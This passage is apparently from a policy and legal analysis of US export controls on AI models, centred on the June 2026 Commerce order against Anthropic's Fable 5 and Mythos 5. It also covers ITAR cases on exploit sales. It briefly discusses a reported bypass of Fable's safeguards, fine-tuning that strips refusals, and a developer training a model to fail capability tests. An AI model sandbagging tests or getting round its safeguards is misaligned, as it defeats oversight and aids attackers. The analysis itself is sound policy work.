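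BIS wrote that note mainly with distillation in mind. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an older, usually larger one, so the new model gains abilities with few training operations of its own. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens written by a model with 500 billion active parameters, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The formula gives only 3 × 10^24 operations for the small model. Under the note, its developer also had to count the operations used to generate the data and, because the larger model was closed, those used to train that model, for a total of about 2.1 × 10^26. If the larger model had been open, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^25 and the small model would have needed no license. The rule was reasonable, but a developer who distills a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know how many operations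 were used to train it.

Neither the formula nor the entry counts the computation a model uses to answer. Many models do better on hard problems if they can reason at length or try several times. For the 500-billion-parameter model, a 100,000-token line of reasoning takes about 10^17 operations, roughly a billionth of its pretraining. That small amount of extra computation may determine whether the model finds a working exploit, and the user can choose to add it long after the exporter has classified the weights.

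### The line in 2026

BIS assumed that the most capable models would also take the most computation to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many used "considerably less". According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the totals aren't below 10^26 merely because the company left that training out.

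If BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, Anthropic could have sent the weights of those models to most of the world without a license under that entry. The threshold might still have covered the company's largest models. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, being above the threshold. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic has not published figures for each model. Even if both models were above it, the entry would have missed other models that were at the frontier when they came out.

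A fixed computation threshold becomes looser over time, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halve every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations will, after three years, be equivalent to one of 8 × 10^26 at the start. ECCN 4E091 had no way to correct for this. Its exclusion for models no better than open ones could only raise the threshold, and BIS specified that the threshold should not fall when methods improved.

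The obvious fix is to lower the training-compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on safety at large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for regulating such developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

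That proposal is for domestic regulation and would suit export control less well. A reporting law requires only some paperwork from the developer of a harmless model, but under 4E091 the developer would face a presumption of denial when it applied for an export license. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, and many of the models it covered might be no better than open models. BIS would have to apply the exclusion for such models far more often, so it would still have to measure ability.

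Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring the result of pretraining through a model's loss, which reflects how well it predicts text. This takes better training methods into account, which is why a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought it "directionally much better than just compute". But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

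Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing voluntary limits on the pace of development, which a company can set by following its own trend. But a control list needs one number that means the same thing for every exporter. Each company measures loss with its own code, so the values aren't comparable between companies, and a developer can shift them by changing its training setup or test format.

### Measuring what a model can do

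A capability threshold would put a model on the control list based on how it performs in tests. Export lists already contain similar entries, such as the one for surveillance systems that recognize targets at more than 3 km. Such a threshold would treat two equally dangerous models alike even if one took ten times as much computation to train, and it would exclude large models that have no dangerous skill. The developer learns whether a model meets the threshold only after training, but that is early enough for export control, because a license is needed only before the weights are exported.

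The simplest common test of a model's hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a short string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system and gives the model a command line. The model passes if it returns the string, which it normally can't do without breaking in. In harder tests, the model has to write a working exploit for a known flaw in an old version of real software, or move through a simulated company network from one computer to the next. Testers usually report the share of tasks the model completes, or how far it gets.

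These scores depend on the test conditions as well as the model. A model that can run its code, read the error message and try again will do better than one that has to write an exploit in a single attempt. A debugger also helps, as does a program that splits the work among several copies of the model. The number of attempts matters most. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and more than 99 percent in 50. An entry that covered models able to "exploit a hardened mail server" would therefore mean little unless it fixed the number of attempts, the budget and the tools. Even then, better tools built a month later might let the same weights pass a test they had failed.

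Safeguards also affect scores. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check questions and answers. If an outside tester can use only the public product, a low score may mean that the model is weak at hacking or that it refused the task. To tell which, the tester needs a version without the safeguards, which the developer has to agree to supply. This is also the version to classify when weights are exported, because the recipient will be able to remove the safeguards.

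Under self-classification, exporters can apply an entry only if the government publishes its criteria. But a developer that has seen the test tasks can train a model to do badly on them, and one that tests carelessly will also get a low score. BIS could publish the type of test and the passing score while a government laboratory keeps the tasks secret, but exporters would then lose some of the certainty that a number like 10^26 gave them.

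A model's capabilities are still a better basis for a control-list entry than the compute used to train it, because they are what make it dangerous. Compute is more useful as a first screen. A low threshold such as 10^25 operations does little harm if crossing it only means that the model must be tested. Officials would also need another way to find small distilled models, because a screen that counts only the developer's own operations would miss them.

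### When a modified model becomes a different item

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and developers and users keep changing models. Suppose a foreign buyer lawfully receives the 500-billion-parameter model, which refuses to write exploits, and trains it further on 100 million tokens of examples in which a model complies with such requests. This takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, or 1/300,000 of the computation used in the original pretraining. The model is the same as before by any measure of computation, but it now writes exploits that the exporter's version refused to write.

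4E091 counted all the computation used to train a model, including earlier training, so fine-tuning could not take a model off the list. But a small amount of additional training would almost never bring a model onto the list, however much it changed the model's behavior. A capability threshold would cover the altered model, but only if someone tested it again, and a foreign buyer would have no reason to do so. Requiring a new classification after every change would be unworkable, since companies adapt models constantly. A better rule would have the first tester try cheap modifications, including removing the safeguards, and classify the original model by the worst result.

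Names and files don't reliably identify AI models. A developer can replace the model behind a hosted product without renaming the product. A digital fingerprint identifies one exact file of weights, but changing a single number in that file changes the fingerprint without noticeably affecting the model.

The two Anthropic models in the June 2026 order, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are a difficult case because they reportedly share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. If the safeguards are separate programs that block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model, both products could run from the same model file. They would then count as one item under a compute threshold, but might count as two under a hacking test of the finished products if one writes exploits and the other mostly doesn't.

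Each answer is right for a different kind of export. A customer who received Fable's weights could turn it into Mythos by switching off the filters, so an entry for weights should treat the two as one item. BIS would likewise have little reason to classify 9-frame and 30-frame thermal cameras separately if a buyer could turn the first into the second by deleting a file. A customer who only sends questions to Anthropic's servers can't switch off the filters, so the safeguards make a real difference for that customer as long as they work. If someone finds a way around them, Fable becomes more like Mythos for every user who learns the method, even without any change by Anthropic or transfer of files.

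## Whether using a hosted AI model is an export

A customer who sends questions to a hosted model gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that letting customers use software remotely like this does not export the software. Then, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, as if access were an export. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

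### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines the basic kind of export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Mailing a hard drive abroad and copying a file to a server in Ireland are both exports.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and its destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston shows a German colleague a controlled production manual, that counts as an export to Germany. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", who include refugees.

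Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or receives it in conversation or in writing. The word "reveals" limits which inspections count. Harvard Law Review's essay on the Anthropic order cites BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

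The same section covers a person who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or decryption key. Suppose an employee sends a friend in Brazil the password to a server holding a model's weights, and the friend copies them. The employee needs the same permission as for sending the weights directly. An ordinary customer's password is different because it only lets the customer ask the model questions.

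The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code", the compiled form of a program. Running object code normally reveals much less than reading the source. A foreign student in Chicago can run a compiled copy of a controlled program without causing a deemed export, but needs permission to read the source code if the program requires a license for the student's country. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so mailing the compiled program to the student's home country is an export.

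For a large AI model, the definitions give these results:

| What happens | Is it an export of the model? |
|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to a data center in Ireland | Yes, because the file leaves the country |
| The developer gives the weights to a Canadian employee in San Francisco | Yes, to Canada, if the weights are technology; no, if they are object code |
| A Japanese visitor in San Francisco reads the model's answers on a screen | Probably not, because the answers don't reveal the weights |
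| A customer in Toronto sends the model questions over the internet | Disputed since June 2026 |

### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS first considered remote computing in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009. A company had asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet so that customers could store data or run programs. BIS replied that this service is not subject to the EAR because the provider doesn't send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider doesn't have to ask about customers' nationality. If a foreign customer takes the results of a calculation out of the country, the provider is not normally the exporter of those results.

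BIS made some exceptions. A provider that sends customers unpublished software or manuals to help them use the service may be exporting those. Americans also need a license for some services, even when no item changes hands, if they know the work will directly assist certain missile projects or chemical or biological weapons.

In January 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to a provider's staff. Because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it doesn't need deemed-export licenses for foreign employees who maintain the servers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

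The last opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a hosted AI model. It considers an online store whose customers use programs on the store's servers without downloading them. The bureau concluded that nobody exports the software, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs this way without the license that a download might require. DeButts (2014), writing for a law firm's technology blog, thought this opinion completed the guidance on how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without export permission.

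But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". This matters little for most online software because a user who uploads a spreadsheet gets back the same information in another form, but an AI model's answer can contain knowledge the user never had. The 2014 opinion therefore supports the view that using a model doesn't export the model, but leaves open whether a particular answer is an export.

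The opinions are not regulations, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to a different result. But companies have relied on them widely, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to a law firm analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The order of June 12

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was for general use and had safeguards to block hacking and other tasks. Mythos was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, Fable was available for little more than three days.

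On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, NewsTimes, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The order expressly covered deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

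Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rulemaking, and other companies may never hear of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before broader public restrictions, but none had previously covered every foreign person in the world.

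Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models that night for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating these two, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

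Talks with the government continued for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the power to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

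*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the restrictions were withdrawn after Anthropic made commitments on security and cooperation, and that Lutnick said the department could reimpose them if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government and Anthropic agree that someone showed officials a way around at least some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was and how the company responded.

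David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In his account, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export order as a reluctant last resort. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

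In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the Commerce Department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for assessing models. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue.

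Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail.

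Anthropic also distinguished between narrow bypasses, which help with particular tasks, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal bypass. The company had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, so it relied on making bypasses narrow or expensive and on monitoring customers' use. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring.

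Other reports complicate both accounts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a bypass. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

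Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with other models. If those models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that information from anyone. But the comparison covers only the flaws found in the demonstration, and a skilled attacker might have got much more from the same technique. The government's case depends on that possibility, and the public accounts do not include enough technical evidence to judge it.

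### The legal authorities

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two authorities. Neither is an entry on the Commerce Control List.

The first authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which requires exporters to get a license if they know that an item is for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in those countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and the rule allows only one narrow license exception.

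*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter mentioned exactly this risk and gave China and Russia as examples. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis. A Russian military intelligence officer trying to break into a foreign network would clearly have a use for such a model.

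But the order applied to everyone, including a nurse in Madrid and a Canadian programmer working at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Under the deemed-export rule, giving that programmer controlled technology is an export to Canada, which is not one of the countries in § 744.22. The department could respond that agents of a listed country can open accounts elsewhere, and that paragraph (b) covers diversion as well as direct sales. That would justify checks on suspicious customers in third countries, but it is hard to read "specific exports" as covering every export of a product to every foreign person.

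The rule's definition of a military-intelligence end use is also narrow. It covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US Munitions List or in certain military entries of the Commerce list, in support of a military intelligence agency. Finding flaws in a bank's software may not qualify, because neither the software nor an ordinary exploit is among those items. The department could instead base the restriction on who the user is, since paragraph (b) separately covers diversion to a military intelligence agency.

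The second authority is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act. It directs the Commerce Department to control technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational and essential to national security. The department may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which describes the June letter well.

The difficulty is that the provision applies to technology identified under subsection (a), which requires a regular process involving several departments and a period for public comment. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would slow its spread. When the department sets the level of control, it must also consider the technology's uses and users, and which countries already face restrictions.

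On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, why it believed it could skip it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for "is informed" letters as for license applications. His answer works well for § 744.22(b), which mentions no such process, but poorly for § 4817, where the interim power depends on an earlier identification.

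The department also cannot use § 4817 to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which includes the sanctions exemption for "informational materials". That exemption does not limit most export controls, but it does limit those issued under § 4817. If a court had decided that a hosted model was informational material, the department would probably have lost this authority, although it could still have relied on § 744.22.

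Sanctions law covers services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out after the 2014 opinion that a cloud company serving a user in Iran could violate Treasury Department sanctions even if BIS saw no export. But the Harvard essay finds sanctions law an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order. The informational-materials exemption would apply directly, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on communications technology doesn't help much either, because it deals with imports from foreign adversaries.

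### Whether the export is the weights

Both authorities apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the government also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things that could count as the export: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

Rozenshtein finds the weights the best fit, since they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic employees who work with the weights and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The company may need some of these employees to fix its safeguards. Over time, the control would also make it harder for American AI companies to hire foreign researchers.

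Even this theory has a gap, because giving the weights to a foreign employee in California is not a deemed export if they are object code and not technology. BIS treated weights as technology when it wrote 4E091, and the Harvard essay also says that direct access to them is probably a release of technology. But under the EAR, technology is information "required" to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify any such item. The letter also controlled the "models" and not their weights, which the firm believes the department had never done before.

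### Whether the export is access

The order makes the most sense if the export is access to the model. Lutnick's letter of June 26 strongly suggests that the department saw it this way. He wrote that safeguards were in place to let trusted partners "access" Mythos, which meant using the model without receiving copies of its weights, so he lifted the license requirement for exports to them.

There is a good policy argument for treating access to a hosted model as an export. An attacker who wants a working exploit doesn't care whose computer runs the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If a hosted model can help a foreign intelligence service as much as a copy on the service's own servers, a rule that ignores access misses most of the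 danger.

The text of the regulations gives weak support for treating the use of a hosted model as an export. According to the Harvard essay, a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and treating an exchange of questions and answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". For users abroad, the department could argue under the other part of the definition of an export, which covers an actual transmission out of the country. But only the model's answers leave the country, and the 2014 opinion found no export of software on very similar facts.

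The essay suggests that the department's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a customer asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. If customers can copy much of what makes the model valuable, giving them access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology.

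The essay makes two objections. First, the possibility that a customer will distill a model is only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Second, the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can often, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it, so the chance that someone might laboriously extract a model's abilities should not be given more weight.

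The second objection is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. A better objection is that distillation depends on volume. Suppose a laboratory collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A customer who asked ten questions a day and got answers of the same length would need about 274 years to collect as many. Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use and investigate networks of linked accounts, but answering one person's question doesn't transfer the model.

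### Whether the export is each dangerous answer

A model's answer does reach the user, so its release is not in doubt. Rozenshtein argues that some answers may themselves be technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. The EAR say "required" instead of "necessary".

Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable to translate a letter, summarize a published report on a mail server's flaw, and explain how to exploit an unpublished flaw. The translation is unrelated to any controlled item. The summary contains only published information, which the EAR exclude. The explanation may be controlled technology under 4E001.c, unless the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure applies.

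This theory is consistent with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS said that using software in the cloud might export technology. But the theory supports controlling only a small share of answers. The Harvard essay objects that the June letter did not refer to individual answers or specify any controlled items that the models would help develop. It also argues that answers a model has not yet written can only be "potential access".

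Rozenshtein recognizes that this theory does not by itself justify a blanket ban. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the controlled answers, so blocking all foreign use was the only safe option. The legal question would then depend on how serious the bypass was. If it opened only a narrow gap, the government could have required Anthropic to block certain answers or suspicious users. If it let anyone get working attacks on demand, a short suspension would be much easier to defend.

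Treating a hosted model's dangerous answers as exports is the most promising basis for a future control, because the answers do leave the country. But such a control would be hard to apply, because the provider would have to judge each answer as the model writes it, often without knowing whether the information is already public or who will receive it.

The June order is best understood as a control on access to the model, although the department supported it with arguments better suited to controls on the model's weights or answers. The existing regulations probably did not authorize the order in that form. A court might still have been reluctant to overrule the government on national security, especially while officials were negotiating a solution.

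### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive ground it was losing. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

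According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the main sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. Its strongest claim was probably that the export statute does not cover access to a hosted model. Claims under the Administrative Procedure Act would have faced an obstacle, because Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. The government could also have argued that its order affected only Legion's foreign staff, and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off the Americans. This would have been technically correct but not very persuasive, since Anthropic had no practical way to comply without cutting them off.

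Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on that question or on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

The government has not ruled out restricting other models. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next AI company cooperate under the administration's voluntary framework for new models. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now know that BIS can restrict their models if they stay outside that framework. A company that receives a similar letter will have to decide within hours whether to comply, and the government may again lift the restriction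 before a court can act.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on remote access when the letter arrived. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, on January 12, 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records a vote of 369 to 22. According to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has S. 3519, a companion bill Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

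The House bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act. The summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) explains that where a BIS license was required, foreign entities could not use controlled items through a cloud network without one.

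Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. If using a model on an American server were already an export, the House would have had little reason to pass it. The inference is reasonable but limited, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes write laws to confirm a power an agency may already have. Courts also usually give little weight to what a later Congress thought an earlier statute meant. The regulations and BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the June order.

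If the bill became law, the government would no longer have to treat a user's question and the model's answer as a release, but it would still have to decide which models to control and for which users. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to semiconductors requires licenses for advanced chips that data centers use to supply Chinese companies with substantial computing power. Licensing chips is less useful for controlling a model on servers in the United States, because the provider may have no controlled item to ship.

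## Hacking and technical help as a defense service

The ITAR have long controlled defense services, a category that covers help even when nobody ships anything. An American generally needs the State Department's approval to provide such help to a foreign person, even if it consists entirely of talk. This category describes the work of people who hack for foreign governments better than any software entry does, and it may also describe some of what AI agents do.

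### What the definition covers

According to eCFR's *Defense service*, the term covers three kinds of activity:

- Assisting or training foreign persons in work on defense articles (the items on the USML), at any stage from design and manufacture to repair, use or destruction.
- Giving foreign persons technical data that the ITAR control.
- Training foreign military units and forces, regular or irregular. This includes informal instruction, correspondence courses and "military advice".

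A retired American soldier who flies abroad to teach a foreign army to use an anti-tank missile is providing a defense service, because the missile is a defense article and the lessons help the army use it. This is true even if the trainer carries nothing on any control list and teaches from memory.

Whether the trainer needs approval depends partly on how the army got its missiles. State usually approves such work through a technical assistance agreement, a contract between the provider and the foreign customer. Under § 124.2 of the ITAR, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*, a trainer doesn't need an agreement to teach the basic operation and maintenance of articles lawfully exported to the same recipient. If the army bought the missiles with State's permission, the trainer can show the crews how to aim, fire and clean them. The exemption doesn't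 cover depot-level overhauls or missiles the army captured from a neighboring country. Lessons in planning an ambush go beyond basic operation and look like military training, which is a defense service even when it involves no listed weapon.

Publication gives less protection for defense services than it does for documents. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that using even public-domain information to train or aid a foreign military unit counts as a defense service. On this reading, an engineer may need approval to use a missile drawing from a library book to teach a foreign army unit.

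Outside military training, the definition of a defense service still depends on the list. In an August 2026 rule in the Federal Register, State noted that helping a foreign person maintain, repair or operate an aircraft described in one Category VIII entry is a defense service. The rule narrowed that entry to exclude certain aircraft modified with survivability equipment. A change in how State describes an aircraft can therefore bring a mechanic's ordinary work under the ITAR or remove it.

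### Hacking for the United Arab Emirates

The best-known use of the category against hackers began with a licensed business. From about 2009, the American company CyberPoint provided cyber services to an intelligence customer in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under agreements approved by the State Department. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* and its statement of facts, the last agreement, from 2014, barred the parties from targeting Americans and required a US agency's approval before anyone released presentations on computer network exploitation, which means breaking into devices to collect data. Few licenses for goods give the government so much say over what the customer does afterwards.

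Around the start of 2016, the UAE government moved the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor. Three CyberPoint managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, moved with it for higher pay. They kept working in the same building, on the same terminals. CyberPoint had warned them, orally and in writing, that they would need their own approval from the State Department, but they never applied for it.

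At DarkMatter, the three managed or supported a group that bought exploits, ran anonymous servers, broke into accounts and devices, and passed the stolen data to UAE agencies. In May 2016 Baier bought an exploit from a US company for about $750,000. It could break into certain smartphones without any action by the owner, but as sold it displayed a notification and collected no data. The group modified it, added malware and an interface for operators, and routed the attacks through servers that hid their origin. The resulting system, which staff called KARMA, could be used against tens of millions of devices.

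That October, Baier paid another US company more than $1.3 million for a package containing a more advanced exploit. The company's owner told Baier that the exploit, as delivered, was EAR99, a catch-all export category for items that rarely need a license. The group built the exploit into KARMA 2, which succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of deployments until the phone maker updated its software in 2017.

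Even if the seller classified the exploit correctly, the Americans who turned it into a working spying system for a foreign government could still need the State Department's approval for providing a defense service. The department's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Baier says that the finished systems fell under USML Category XI(b), which covers intelligence electronics and software, so helping foreign persons develop and use them was a defense service under Category XI(d).

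In September 2021 the three men settled with the Justice Department. The charging document, called an *Information*, accused them of conspiring to provide defense services without a license. A second count concerned computer fraud and the misuse of login credentials. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, roughly what each had earned at DarkMatter after US federal income tax. They also had to cooperate with the FBI, permanently give up US security clearances, and stay out of work involving ITAR exports or services. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and promised to drop it if the men complied.

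The State Department reached its own settlements with the three in August 2022, according to its *U.S. Department of State Concludes Settlements of Alleged Export Violations* (2022). They accepted a three-year ban on taking part in ITAR business "without admitting or denying" State's allegations, although they had already admitted the underlying facts under oath to the Justice Department. State counted against Baier the fact that it would have refused to approve some of the work.

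Because of the settlements, no judge or jury decided whether KARMA belonged on the USML. The classification came from an opinion that State gave the FBI in August 2019, more than three years after the work began. The government had strong evidence of purpose, since the group built KARMA for an intelligence agency. Its case was weaker on the link to the electromagnetic spectrum that XI(b) requires. A radio receiver plainly has that link, but KARMA used flaws in phone software. The statement of facts mentions that the phones' messages traveled over networks using "a range of radio frequencies", presumably to establish the link.

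A defense lawyer could have objected that, on this reading, nearly every attack on a wireless device exploits the spectrum. XI(b) would then cover much of the spyware that the Commerce Department's intrusion-software entries also describe. The government could have pointed to the words "regardless of transmission medium" in XI(b). The case is good evidence of how State and federal prosecutors read the entry, but it isn't binding precedent.

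### The Trenchant exploits

Peter Williams sold hacking tools to a more hostile buyer, but prosecutors charged him with a different crime. Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and close allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) reports that he received $1.3 million.

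On October 29, 2025, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million in restitution, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million.

On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and State Departments imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that State acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had never used before. Americans now generally can't deal with Operation Zero, however the exploit is classified for export.

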